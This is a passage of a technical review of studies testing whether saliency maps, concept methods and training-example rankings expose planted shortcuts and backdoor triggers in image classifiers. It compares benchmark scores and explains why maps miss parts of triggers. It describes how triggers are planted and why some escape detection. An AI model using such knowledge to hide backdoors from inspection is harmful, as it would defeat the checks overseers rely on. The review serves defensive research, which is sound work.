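Adebayo and colleagues trained networks with planted shortcuts to test what explanations reveal. They used three tasks: classifying hand radiographs into five stages of bone development, grading arthritis in knee radiographs, and identifying ten dog breeds. The shortcuts were a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. In each case the shortcut accompanied one class, which was the pre-puberty stage for the hand radiographs.

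They measured each network's reliance on the shortcut directly, using a "spurious score", their version of the attack success rate. They counted a network as relying on a shortcut if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three shortcuts and every class. They trained five networks with different random seeds for each condition and averaged the results.

They tested four map methods: the gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation. To compare maps, they used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which measures how alike two images look and equals 1 for identical images. They read scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. Some of their comparisons use a ground-truth mask, an ideal map that marks only the pixels of the shortcut. There were four comparisons:

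- The known-signal measure compares the shortcut network's map of a tagged image with the mask. A high score is good.
- The cause-for-concern measure compares the maps that a shortcut network and a normal network produce for the same clean image. A high score means that the user is unlikely to notice anything wrong.
- The false-alarm measure makes the same comparison on a tagged image. A high score is bad, because the normal network does not rely on the tag.
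- A variant of the false-alarm measure compares the normal network's map of a tagged image with the mask. A high score is bad here too.

The results for the tag were as follows.

| Task and method | Known signal | Cause for concern | False alarm | False alarm against mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand, gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Hand, SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Hand, integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
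| Hand, Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Knee, gradient | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Knee, SmoothGrad | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Knee, integrated gradients | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Knee, Guided Backpropagation | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Dogs, gradient | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Dogs, SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Dogs, integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
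| Dogs, Guided Backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.81 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the first column that maps can detect a visible shortcut that the user already suspects, and they report similar findings for the stripes. But a good match with the mask is weak evidence that a network relies on the tag, because the last column shows that maps can also match the mask well when the network does not rely on the tag. On the hand radiographs, the match is clearly worse for such a network, by 0.09 to 0.21. On the dog photographs, it is nearly as good, and for the gradient it is better (0.76 against 0.71).

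SSIM may be part of the problem. A mask that marks one small tag is almost entirely blank, so a mostly dark map can resemble it without highlighting the tag. Similarly, *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2024) reports that one method's maps had high SSIM scores because few of their pixels were bright, although the bright regions were in different places.

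The blur was much harder to detect. Known-signal scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.35, even though the user is assumed to know about the blur. The size of this effect is uncertain because a separate appendix table for the hand radiographs, with different labels, gives scores of 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison.

### Would the differences alert anyone?

For an engineer who does not suspect a shortcut, the "cause for concern" column matters most. Adebayo and colleagues conclude from it that the maps do not reveal an unknown tag or stripe. By their definition, a high score would support that conclusion, but only Guided Backpropagation scores high or moderately high, at 0.64 to 0.75. The other three methods score between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak similarity or just above it on the paper's scale. Taken at face value, these lower scores mean that the shortcut changed those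 three methods' maps a great deal, even on clean images.

A large difference between two maps might still not alert the engineer, because she has one network and no normal twin to compare it with. Even with a twin, she would need to know how much the maps of two normal networks usually differ. Adebayo and colleagues could have measured this, since they trained five networks of each kind, but they do not report it. Their scale is based instead on comparing unrelated images, which have an SSIM close to zero.

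Other studies suggest that two normal networks can differ about as much. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, trained pairs of networks with the same design on the same chest radiographs, without planting anything. The two networks in each pair were about equally accurate. The SSIM between their SmoothGrad maps of the same image averaged 0.176 for networks that detect a collapsed lung and 0.270 for networks that detect pneumonia. It was also below 0.5 for gradient and integrated gradients maps. SmoothGrad maps from a single network for randomly paired images were more alike, at 0.314 and 0.315.

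These figures are not strictly comparable with the cause-for-concern scores, because the networks were different and Arun and colleagues used raw maps with positive and negative values. But the figures make it plausible that two normal networks would also score 0.32 to 0.42. If so, the cause-for-concern scores would reflect ordinary variation between training runs and give no information about the shortcut.

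Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, measured this variation with many more networks. They trained 30 networks on the same ten classes of photographs, changing only the random choices made in training, and all 30 reached an accuracy of 87.4% to 89.1%. They then computed the average gradient map for each image and compared its overall size $\lVert\mu\rVert$ with the overall spread $\lVert\sigma\rVert$ of the individual maps around it. The ratio averaged 0.59. The share of a typical map's squared intensity that comes from the common average is therefore roughly

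$$\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2+\lVert\sigma\rVert^2} = \frac{0.59^2}{0.59^2+1} \approx 0.26$$

About three quarters comes from the particular training run. For some images, such as a picture of a golf ball, a single network's map highlighted regions that hardly overlapped with those in the average map. Woerl and colleagues found that SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM also vary between training runs, to different degrees. An engineer who sees an odd bright patch on a clean image therefore has little reason to blame a shortcut.

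Another likely explanation for Guided Backpropagation's high scores is that its maps depend little on the network's weights. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the top, and found that the Guided Backpropagation maps hardly changed. When Arun and colleagues did the same, the maps from before and after randomisation stayed more alike than maps of unrelated images until the randomisation reached the lowest layer. Such a method would give two networks similar maps whether or not one of them had a shortcut.

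So the cause-for-concern scores do not show whether maps of clean images contain traces of a shortcut. A score well below the score for two normal networks would be evidence of traces, and an equal score would suggest that there are none. The same team's 200-person study is better evidence that people fail to notice unknown shortcuts.

### Concepts and training examples

Adebayo and colleagues also tested two kinds of explanation that do not produce maps. The first, concept activation, measures how much a class score depends on a concept that the user defines with example images. To test for a tag, the user collects images with tags, and a linear classifier learns to tell them from other images using the values they produce in one of the network's inner layers. The classifier gives a direction in that layer that represents "tag", and the method calculates how the class score changes along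 that direction.

For the hand radiographs, the team used six medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, each with 325 images annotated by a radiologist. They also used the planted shortcuts as concepts. When they tested for the tag or the stripes, the method showed that the network relied on them, but it did poorly at detecting reliance on the blur. It was also less prone to false alarms than the maps.

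A statistical test using only the medical concepts found no significant difference between shortcut networks and normal ones. A difference may still have existed, but the method did not reveal a tag that the user had not thought to test. Software can propose concepts automatically by cutting images into segments, but in the trial this isolated the tag in only 25% of the images and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

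The second alternative ranks training images by how much each one influences the network's error on a given test image. If the test image has a tag and the network relies on tags, more of the top-ranked training images have tags too. A user could notice this, but only with a tagged test image and a reason to look for the pattern. With clean images, there was again no significant difference between shortcut networks and normal ones.

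A common quality check for these rankings could even mislead the user. It measures the share of top-ranked training images that belong to the same class as the test image, assuming that a sound network relies on similar cases. This share was higher in the networks with a shortcut, presumably because all the tagged training images belong to one class, so the check would have made a faulty network look more trustworthy than a normal one.

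### A classifier that reads the maps

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, dispute the conclusion that explanations are ineffective against unknown shortcuts. They first show that the SSIM measures can be uninformative by constructing a set of ideal maps, which mark the shortcut wherever a perfect method should, and a set of pure noise. The ideal maps had a cause-for-concern score of 0.991 and the noise 0.996, so the measure could not distinguish a perfect method from a useless one.

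Adebayo and colleagues found an SSIM below 0.00023 for two images of random noise, so the two teams evidently scaled their maps or set up the index differently. The cutoffs for "weak" and "high" similarity in one study therefore do not apply to another.

Cardozo and colleagues propose training a classifier to predict from an explanation whether the network behind it has a shortcut. For each shortcut, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not, all with different random starting weights. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on explanations from the remaining 30, using images that were not in its training data. Because the classifier is tested on new networks, it cannot succeed by memorising the quirks of individual training runs. This largely makes up for the missing comparison between normal networks.

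The theory behind the method concerns how much the two groups of explanations overlap. For a perfect classifier, the average loss in bits would be

$$\text{loss} = 1 - D_{JS}$$

where $D_{JS}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if the two groups have the same distribution and 1 if they do not overlap at all. Real classifiers were usually not accurate enough for this to hold, so the published score is simply the share of correct guesses. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The noise maps scored 0.512 and the ideal ones 0.823.

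The real tests used two collections of simple computer-generated pictures, dSprites and 3dshapes. The networks had to name the shape in each picture, and the shortcut was a small square in a corner, a vertical stripe, or noise over the whole picture. The hardest case for the classifier was a clean image from a class unrelated to the shortcut.

| Pictures and shortcut | Integrated gradients | Training-example ranking | Concept extraction |
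|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 0.590 | 0.860 | 0.578 |
| dSprites, stripe | 0.689 | 0.829 | 0.596 |
| dSprites, noise | 0.610 | 0.707 | 0.652 |
| 3dshapes, square | 1.00 | 0.615 | 0.562 |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 0.997 | 0.844 | 0.636 |
| 3dshapes, noise | 0.984 | 0.645 | 0.566 |

Every score is above 0.5. For dSprites, the integrated-gradients scores were higher still on clean images from the class that was paired with the shortcut, between 0.837 and 0.901. Learning the shortcut therefore changed how these networks behave on images without it, so the silent detector describes them poorly. For 3dshapes with the square, the maps had a cause-for-concern score of 0.828, which Adebayo and colleagues would call high similarity. The classifier was still right every time, so maps that are similar by that measure can contain enough information to identify the faulty network.

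The large gap between dSprites and 3dshapes for integrated gradients may come from their backgrounds. The dSprites images show white shapes on black, and if the baseline was also black, every background pixel scores zero, including those where the square would appear. The 3dshapes scenes are in colour throughout, so traces of the trigger can show up anywhere in the map.

These results do not give the engineer a usable test. The classifier learned from 70 networks that relied on the same shortcut it was later tested on, so the shortcut was unknown only in that the test images didn't contain it. The engineer has one network and no labelled examples of its fault. Cardozo and colleagues also chose the strength of each shortcut to make the networks rely on it as much as possible, and their pictures are much simpler than radiographs. A backdoor from a few poisoned images in a large network might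 leave fainter traces. The classifier may also have learned some other systematic difference between the two ways of training the networks.

People can't simply replace the classifier. Cardozo and colleagues saw no obvious sign that a person could use in the 3dshapes maps for clean images of unaffected classes, although the classifier was at least 98% accurate on them. If the shortcut is unknown, a method would have to find such traces without labelled examples, as some methods that compare many maps try to do.

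## How much of a visible trigger the maps recover

An engineer who has only clean images may learn nothing from their maps. A much easier case is an image with a visible trigger that makes the network choose the target class. The map then only has to locate the trigger, and researchers have scored how well different methods do this.

In single examples, the map often appears to find the trigger. In *Explainability Matters* (2021), the Grad-CAM map of a chest radiograph shifted towards the breastbone when the image had a trigger there. In *Beyond Small Patches* (2026), Grad-CAM maps of clean images centred on the main object, while maps of images with a patch were brightest around the patch, in either a compact or a scattered region. In other examples, the map misses the trigger. *What Do You See?* (Lin, Lee and Celik, 2020) shows a photograph of a harvester with a yellow square in the corner.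 The square made the network classify the picture as a fish, but the map highlighted the hay. Researchers can find examples to support either view, so averages over many images are more informative.

### Seven methods on 36 networks

Lin and colleagues planted triggers in VGG-16, ResNet-50 and AlexNet, three standard ImageNet classifiers. Eighteen of their 36 networks had a single trigger, a grey square 20, 40 or 60 pixels wide, which was always in the bottom right corner or at a random position. The other 18 networks each had eight triggers, which differed in texture, colour or shape and had separate target classes. The single triggers succeeded on 82% to 100% of images and the multiple ones on 36% to 99%. From a sample of 100 test images, the team kept those that the network classified correctly without the trigger but misclassified with it.

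The methods tested were the gradient, Guided Backpropagation, Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM, occlusion, LIME and feature ablation. Feature ablation resembles occlusion but alters fixed groups of pixels instead of sliding a square across the image.

To turn a map into a definite claim about the trigger's location, Lin and colleagues ran an edge detector on the map and drew the smallest rectangle around all the edges it found. They then compared this rectangle $B'$ with the rectangle $B$ around the real trigger, using a score called intersection over union:

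$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area of } B \cap B'}{\text{area of } B \cup B'}$$

The first score equals 1 if the rectangles coincide and 0 if they don't overlap. The second score, the recovery rate, measures whether the rectangle contains what caused the error. The team replaced everything inside the rectangle with the original pixels and counted how often the network returned to the correct class. The table below averages their published results over all 36 networks.

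| Method | Intersection over union | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.52 | 70% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.49 | 68% |
| Gradient | 0.44 | 76% |
| Occlusion | 0.44 | 72% |
| Feature ablation | 0.42 | 77% |
| LIME | 0.39 | 89% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.30 | 64% |

Lin and colleagues concluded that only LIME can uncover the whole trigger and that the other six methods fail to mark it completely. The recovery rates support singling out LIME, but it ranks sixth of the seven by intersection over union. In the version published in 2021, they softened the conclusion slightly, writing that the other methods "often fail" to identify the trigger.

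The two scores disagree mainly because they treat oversized rectangles differently. On the ResNet-50 with a 20-pixel trigger in the corner, Grad-CAM had an intersection over union of only 0.16 but a recovery rate of 100%. A 50-by-50-pixel rectangle containing the whole trigger would give exactly this result. A rectangle around the entire image would restore every pixel, so its recovery would be perfect even though the map had located nothing. The third score, the share of pixels that still differ from the original after the replacement, would also be perfect.

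Oversized rectangles may therefore explain part of LIME's success. For the triggers that differed in shape, LIME's intersection over union was between 0.13 and 0.18 on all six networks, while its recovery rate was between 75% and 100%. If its rectangles contained the whole trigger, they were about six to eight times the trigger's area. The rectangle may be more at fault than the map, since one bright speck far from the trigger can stretch the rectangle across the picture.

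If the rectangle is slightly too small, the trigger can still work. In one AlexNet example, the rectangle covered nearly all of a small trigger, but the few remaining pixels still caused the misclassification. Lin and colleagues therefore warn against relying on maps to remove triggers from images.

### Size, position and network

Larger triggers were not easier to remove. On the networks with a single trigger, LIME's average recovery rate fell from 94% for 20-pixel squares to 67% for 60-pixel squares. The plain gradient stayed at about 75% and had the highest average for the largest squares. Lin and colleagues also note that large triggers left more pixels unrestored, but they measured these pixels as a share of the whole image, so missing a quarter of a 60-pixel square counts nine times as much as missing a quarter of a 20-pixel one.

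Occlusion had an average intersection over union of 0.55 for triggers in the corner but only about 0.34 for triggers at random positions. This is probably because the occluding square moves in fixed steps that may not line up with the trigger.

No method was best on every network. Among the networks with a single trigger, the plain gradient had the highest intersection over union on four of the six AlexNets but on none of the 12 others. The overall averages are more reliable than any single row of the results, because some rows seem to be based on very few images. For one VGG-16, every recovery rate is a multiple of a quarter, and for one ResNet-50, every rate is a multiple of a seventh, which suggests that as few as four and seven images remained after the team discarded the unsuitable ones.

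### Sixteen methods against an edge detector

Casper and colleagues tested more methods on fewer triggers. They used their ResNet-50 with the smiley-face trigger and a VGG-19 with the same four planted patches, which showed a smiley face, a clownfish, a green star and a strawberry. Each patch measured 64 by 64 pixels in a 224 by 224 image, and they blurred its borders so that the networks would not simply learn to react to sharp edges.

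They took 16 methods from Captum, a software library of explanation methods, and applied them to 100 images with patches. Six of the methods alter the image and observe the output, and the rest use gradients. The ground-truth mask $G$ had the value 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere. The score for a map $M$ was its correlation with the mask:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (M_i-\bar M)(G_i-\bar G)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (M_i-\bar M)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (G_i-\bar G)^2}}$$

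Here $\bar M$ and $\bar G$ are averages over all pixels. A correlation of 1 means the map matches the mask apart from its overall brightness and contrast, and 0 means no linear relationship.

A simple edge detector, which only marks outlines in the picture, served as a baseline. A map that reflects what the network does should be able to beat it. Only occlusion did so consistently. The gradient, LIME, feature ablation, feature permutation and Shapley value sampling were only slightly better on average. The other ten methods, including integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation, did not beat the edge detector on average.

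Occlusion's top ranking does not fit well with the earlier benchmark. Lin and colleagues tested VGG-16 and ResNet-50 with 60-pixel square triggers at random positions, and occlusion had the lowest intersection over union of all seven methods, at 0.10 and 0.11. The triggers were nearly the same size as Casper's patches, and the networks were similar or identical in design. The difference may come from the scoring or from the size of the occluding square. Lin and colleagues used default settings throughout and acknowledge that others might have worked better.

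Casper and colleagues do not discuss this conflict. They know of no earlier debugging test that included occlusion, and they warn that the method is known to struggle with small features, large features and sets of features. Their result shows that occlusion can find a patch of this kind, but an engineer who does not know the trigger's size cannot choose an occluding square of a suitable size.

### How the scoring rule changes the verdict

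In the first version of their study, titled *Benchmarking Interpretability Tools for Deep Neural Networks*, the same team used a different score. They measured the average difference between the map and the mask over all $n$ pixels:

$$E = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |M_i - G_i|$$

The second baseline was a blank map with the value 0 everywhere. Most methods usually beat the edge detector, but only occlusion frequently beat the blank map. Although the blank map contains no information, its advantage comes largely from how the scores are calculated.

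A patch of 64 by 64 pixels covers 8.2% of the image. The blank map is wrong by 1 on those pixels and right everywhere else, so its average error is 0.082. Anyone would see the trigger at once in a map that scores every trigger pixel 1 and every other pixel 0.1, and that map's correlation with the mask is 1. But it is wrong by 0.1 on the remaining 91.8% of the image, so its average error is 0.092, which is worse than the blank map's.

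More generally, a map that marks the trigger perfectly but gives every other pixel the value $b$ loses to the blank map whenever

$$b\,(1-0.082) > 0.082, \quad\text{that is,}\quad b > 0.089$$

Faint scores across the background are therefore enough to make a map fail the test. But Casper and colleagues note that a map could beat the blank one by highlighting only a single pixel of the trigger. They also acknowledge that a map that loses to the blank one can still be informative.

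The published version uses correlation and drops the blank map, whose correlation is undefined because its values do not vary. But a few extreme pixels can dominate a correlation. The table compares four hypothetical maps of the same patch. Its last column gives the trigger recall, the share of trigger pixels that are among the map's highest-scoring 8.2% of pixels, with ties broken at random.

| Map | Pixel error | Correlation | Trigger recall |
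|---|---|---|---|
| 0 everywhere | 0.082 | undefined | 8% |
| Whole trigger 1, elsewhere 0.1 | 0.092 | 1.00 | 100% |
| A quarter of the trigger 1, elsewhere 0 | 0.061 | 0.48 | 30% |
| Ten trigger pixels 1, rest of trigger 0.01, elsewhere 0 | 0.081 | 0.24 | 100% |

The map that misses three quarters of the trigger has the lowest pixel error. The second map has the highest correlation, and the second and fourth maps tie for the highest trigger recall. The fourth map is plausible because it resembles a gradient map before the software caps the highest scores.

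The rankings of real methods are just as sensitive to the choice of score. *AttributionLab* (2023) ranked eight methods in a controlled setting where the researchers knew which pixels mattered. LIME came first and integrated gradients seventh when the maps were compared with those pixels. But integrated gradients came first in two popular tests that don't require knowing which pixels matter. One test removes pixels in order of their attribution scores, the other adds them, and both track how the output changes.

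Casper's comparison with the edge detector is better evidence against the maps than the comparison with a blank map. A blank map has an advantage under pixel error because the trigger is small, whereas the edge detector has to mark something to score well under correlation. Even so, the result concerns how well the maps match the full outline of the patch, and a person might recognise the smiley face from a map that marks only part of it.

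### Replacing the top-ranked pixels

Yang and colleagues designed their benchmark, BackX, to avoid some of these problems. They planted triggers in networks trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), GTSRB (German traffic signs) and ImageNet. The main visible trigger was a watermark blended into the image at 50% opacity. On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB they also used an invisible trigger, a faint pattern that a separate network generates for each image.

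BackX takes the highest-scoring share $k$ of the pixels directly from the map, without drawing a rectangle. If $\tilde x$ is the image with the trigger, $x$ is the clean original, and $S$ is 1 for the selected pixels and 0 for the others, the repaired image is

$$\hat x = \tilde x\,(1-S) + x\,S$$

The network then classifies the repaired image $\hat x$. If the map has found the trigger, few repaired images should still be assigned to the target class. Because the replacement pixels come from the clean original, a repaired image should be closer to ordinary images than one with grey holes, although Yang and colleagues concede that a small difference may remain.

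The second score, trigger recall, only compares the selected pixels with the ground-truth mask $S^*$:

$$\text{trigger recall} = \frac{\text{number of pixels in both } S \text{ and } S^*}{\text{number of pixels in } S^*}$$

When $k$ equals the trigger's share of the image, trigger recall is also the share of selected pixels that belong to the trigger. A map therefore cannot score well by marking too large an area, which was possible with Lin and colleagues' recovery rate.

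The team tested nine methods in three families. The first was Grad-CAM and FullGrad, which both stretch maps from inner layers, though FullGrad includes further terms from the network. The second was the gradient, SmoothGrad and Guided Grad-CAM. The third was integrated gradients and three variants with different baselines or paths. The second and third families generally beat the first, and SmoothGrad was among the best at locating the trigger.

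The gradient family did best on CIFAR-10, while the integrated-gradients family did best on GTSRB and was the more stable of the two across datasets. Results for Grad-CAM, FullGrad and the plain gradient also varied with the network's design when the team compared several ResNets on ImageNet.

BackX leaves out occlusion, LIME and SHAP because Yang and colleagues consider such methods unreliable and slow. These methods can be slow; Lin and colleagues needed more than 75 seconds for each feature-ablation map of a VGG-16. But LIME and occlusion performed best in the other two benchmarks, so BackX cannot establish which method locates triggers best without testing them.

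Guided Grad-CAM located triggers better than Grad-CAM alone in both BackX and the benchmark by Lin and colleagues. In Casper's test, however, Guided Grad-CAM was among the methods that did not beat the edge detector on average.

### Half-repaired predictions

Yang and colleagues also measured how far each repair moved the network's outputs. For the target class $t$, they calculated how much of the trigger's effect on the logit $S_t$ was left:

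$$\Delta_t = \frac{S_t(\hat x)-S_t(x)}{S_t(\tilde x)-S_t(x)}$$

Suppose the trigger raises the target logit from 2 to 12, and the repair lowers it to 4. Then $\Delta_t$ is 0.2, so the repair removed 80% of the effect. A similar score measures how much of the original class's logit has returned.

All nine methods were better at weakening the target class than at restoring the original one, so a defender might disable the backdoor without recovering the correct prediction. The second score, for restoring the original class, also guards against methods that find pixels that disrupt the target class when altered but didn't cause the prediction.

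The gradient and integrated-gradients families did well on invisible triggers, and even the coarse Grad-CAM was competitive. But these triggers were fragile. On larger images, replacing random pixels was enough to undo them, so the team left ImageNet out of this test. A low attack success rate after the repair may therefore mean that the trigger was easy to damage rather than that the map had found it.

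### What the display settings change

BackX also measures how the settings a user chooses before seeing a map affect the attack success rate and trigger recall. Yang and colleagues fixed the number of replaced pixels at the size of the trigger and changed one setting at a time.

The team first compared signed scores with absolute values. The choice made little difference to Grad-CAM, but the gradient family consistently did better with absolute values on all three datasets. Integrated gradients and its variants also tended to benefit, but less on datasets with darker images. The team suggests this is because darker images are closer to the usual black baseline.

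The choice between logits and probabilities also affected the families differently. Grad-CAM and FullGrad did better when they explained the probability, while the integrated-gradients family did better with the logit. For the gradient family, the effect on the attack success rate varied, but the logit gave better trigger recall. These differences shrank as the number of classes grew, so the choice matters most for classifiers with few classes, as many medical classifiers have.

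A third choice is the baseline. When the researchers recalculated the integrated-gradients family's scores with more carefully chosen baselines, its results improved on all three datasets.

A benchmark that uses one setting for every method may therefore favour some of them. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) takes absolute values of all maps and rescales them to 0–1 before scoring. This makes the scores comparable, but going by the BackX results, it probably helps the gradient family more than Grad-CAM. Yang and colleagues instead choose a setting for each family, using absolute values only for the gradient family and probabilities only for Grad-CAM and FullGrad.

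The paper describes these settings inconsistently. The main text says that the integrated-gradients family explains logits, but the appendix says that it explains probabilities. The experiments show that this choice affects the results, so the ranking of the methods is also uncertain.

### More visible triggers were not easier to find

Yang and colleagues also tested whether maps mark bolder triggers more reliably. They varied the opacity $\alpha$ of the watermark, where $v$ is the trigger pattern and $x$ the image underneath:

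$$\text{watermarked pixel} = \alpha v + (1-\alpha)x$$

The trigger's opacity ranged from 10% to 100% on the small images and from 30% to 100% on ImageNet. At every opacity, the trigger succeeded on at least 98.7% of images.

Trigger recall did not rise with opacity. In the team's displayed examples, the maps recovered bolder triggers less well than fainter ones. After the repair, more images were sometimes still classified as the target class when the trigger was bolder. Varying the share of poisoned training images from 0.1% to 10% had little effect.

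Yang and colleagues conjecture that a bold trigger is so easy to learn that the network's weights hardly need to adjust to it, and the gradients therefore emphasize it less. The finding covers only the methods in BackX. Even so, how easily a person can see a trigger in the image is a poor guide to whether the map will mark it.

### Triggers that depend on the rest of the image

All three benchmarks mostly use trigger patterns that work more or less regardless of the image underneath. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) argues that such triggers represent only one kind of feature that networks use. The researchers trained CIFAR-10 networks with four kinds of backdoor, each with a success rate above 99%, and computed Guided Backpropagation maps of images with triggers. They then fed each map back into the network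 as an input image.

For two of the backdoors, including the simple patches of the original BadNets attack, the network usually made the same decision from the map alone. Of the other two, one tailored its trigger to each image and the other slightly warped the whole picture. For these, the decision usually changed, although the maps in the published examples highlighted the trigger. Zheng and colleagues conclude that these triggers need the surrounding image to work. They found both behaviours in ordinary images too, so a method's score on pasted patches may not predict how well it explains ordinary decisions.

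Some defenders use the maps only to narrow down a search. *Evolutionary Trigger Detection and Lightweight Model Repair Based Backdoor Defense* (2024) draws a rectangle around the region where the Grad-CAM score exceeds 0.7, enlarges the rectangle, and uses a search algorithm to find the exact trigger inside it. The extra steps are necessary because Grad-CAM does not always capture the whole trigger, and on a clean image the high-scoring region usually contains the features of the real object. The defence therefore has to test whether the pattern it finds controls the prediction.

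## Why a map marks only part of a trigger

If a map marks only half of a trigger, the explanation method may have missed the other half, or the network may not use it. Small calculations show how a method can miss something the network uses. Finding out which parts matter requires testing them on the network.

### When either half is enough

Let $a$ and $b$ stand for the two halves of a trigger, with 1 for present and 0 for absent, and let the score for the target class be

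$$S = 1 - \max(0,\ 1 - a - b)$$

The score is 0 without the trigger, reaches 1 when $a + b = 1$, and stays at 1 as $a + b$ increases further, so either half of the trigger alone is enough to produce a score of 1. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a small network like this to illustrate saturation, in which an output no longer responds to small changes in the inputs that produced it.

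When the whole trigger is present, $a = b = 1$ and the gradient is 0 for both halves. SmoothGrad hardly helps, because with noise of standard deviation 0.15, $a + b$ falls below 1 in only about one noisy copy in a million. Occlusion doesn't change the score unless its square covers both halves at once, because either half alone keeps the score at 1. When the square does cover both, the score drops by 1.

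Integrated gradients with a zero baseline increases both halves together from 0 to 1. The gradient for each half is 1 until both reach 0.5 and 0 after that, so it averages 0.5 and each half gets a score of 0.5. Shrikumar and colleagues' DeepLIFT method gives the same result.

LIME's result depends on how it weights the altered copies. If it fits a linear model with a constant term and weights all four combinations of hidden and visible halves equally, each half scores 0.5. But LIME normally gives less weight to copies that differ more from the original, so the copy with both halves hidden, the only one in which the classifier's score changes, counts least. With weights of 1 for the original, 0.5 for each copy with one half hidden and 0.1 for the copy with both hidden, each half scores only 0.2.

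Other triggers work only if both halves are present. The score for such a trigger could be $\max(0,\ a + b - 1)$, which is 1 for the whole trigger and 0 for either half alone. The table compares the two kinds of trigger at $a = b = 1$.

| Method | Either half is enough | Both halves are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Gradient times input | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Hiding one half at a time | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
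| Integrated gradients | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Integrated gradients and Shapley values mark the whole trigger, but their maps are the same in both cases. A defender who wants to disable the trigger can't tell from the maps whether removing one half would be enough.

Integrated gradients can also miss a part that the network needs if the two parts differ in strength, as in the earlier example of $\min(c, d)$. Shrikumar and colleagues found this in a network trained to recognise simulated DNA sequences containing both of two short patterns. Gradient times input and integrated gradients occasionally gave a clear instance of one pattern a total score of zero or less. A version of DeepLIFT that treats positive and negative contributions separately corrected this.

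### How common saturation is

Saturation seems to depend on the task. Shrikumar and colleagues used several methods to choose which pixels to erase when turning one handwritten digit into another. Integrated gradients did about as well as gradient times input, which suggested to them that saturation is uncommon in digit classifiers. It is easier to find in Inception V4, a large photograph classifier. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) plots the network's output as photographs fade in from a baseline. The output for the correct class rises early and then barely changes.

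Explaining a probability adds another source of saturation, because a probability can't rise above 1. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a two-class model whose logit is $x_1 + x_2$, with a baseline of zero. The probability at the baseline is 0.5, so the inputs' scores can add up to at most 0.5. If $x_1 = 50$ and $x_2 = 0$, then $x_1$ scores 0.5. If both are 100, each scores 0.25, even though $x_1$ now adds twice as much to the logit. A trigger made of several strong parts could look fainter in such a map than a trigger with a single, weaker part.

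Some of the failures in the backdoor benchmark by Lin and colleagues look like the result of redundancy in the trigger. On VGG-16, the gradient marked only the edges of the larger triggers, and the network could still choose the target class after the team restored the original pixels in the marked region. They concluded that this region was not relevant enough to the error. But if several parts of a trigger are each enough to cause the error, a map could correctly mark one of them and removing it would still make no difference.

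### Triggers in the baseline colour

With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives black pixels a score of zero because they don't change along the path. A completely black trigger therefore scores zero however strongly the network responds to it. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows the same problem in an ordinary photograph of a killer whale, where the map leaves out the black parts of the animal. A map would likewise leave out the black half of a black-and-white chequered trigger, even if the network used every pixel.

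Choosing another constant colour as the baseline would hide triggers of that colour instead. For many networks, the software subtracts an average colour from the pixel values before passing them in, so a baseline of zeros is a greyish image and the map would not mark a trigger of that grey.

The baseline can also determine which side of an edge the map marks. Suppose a network detects a trigger, a dark patch on a light background, by computing $\max(0,\ s - p)$, where $s$ is the brightness of the surroundings and $p$ that of the patch. In the image, $s = 1$ and $p = 0$, so the output is 1. With a black baseline, only the surroundings change along the path, so they score 1 and the patch scores 0. With a white baseline, only the patch changes, so it scores 1 and the surroundings score 0. The trigger would therefore look unimportant in the first map, which highlights only the area around it.

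*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* compares several alternative baselines, each of which has a weakness. With a blurred copy of the image as the baseline, pixels that differ from their neighbours score higher. The middle of a large, evenly coloured trigger keeps nearly the same colour after blurring, so it scores close to zero and the map shows mainly the trigger's outline. A baseline of random colours does not consistently miss any particular colour, but some of its pixels will match the image by chance.

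Expected gradients reduces the effect of such matches by averaging over many baselines. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) compares it with integrated gradients on Inception V4, using 200 samples for each. Integrated gradients with a black baseline failed to highlight black pixels, while expected gradients doesn't force any particular colour to score zero. A user who suspects a black trigger could also compute a second map with a white baseline.

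### Triggers smaller than a grid cell

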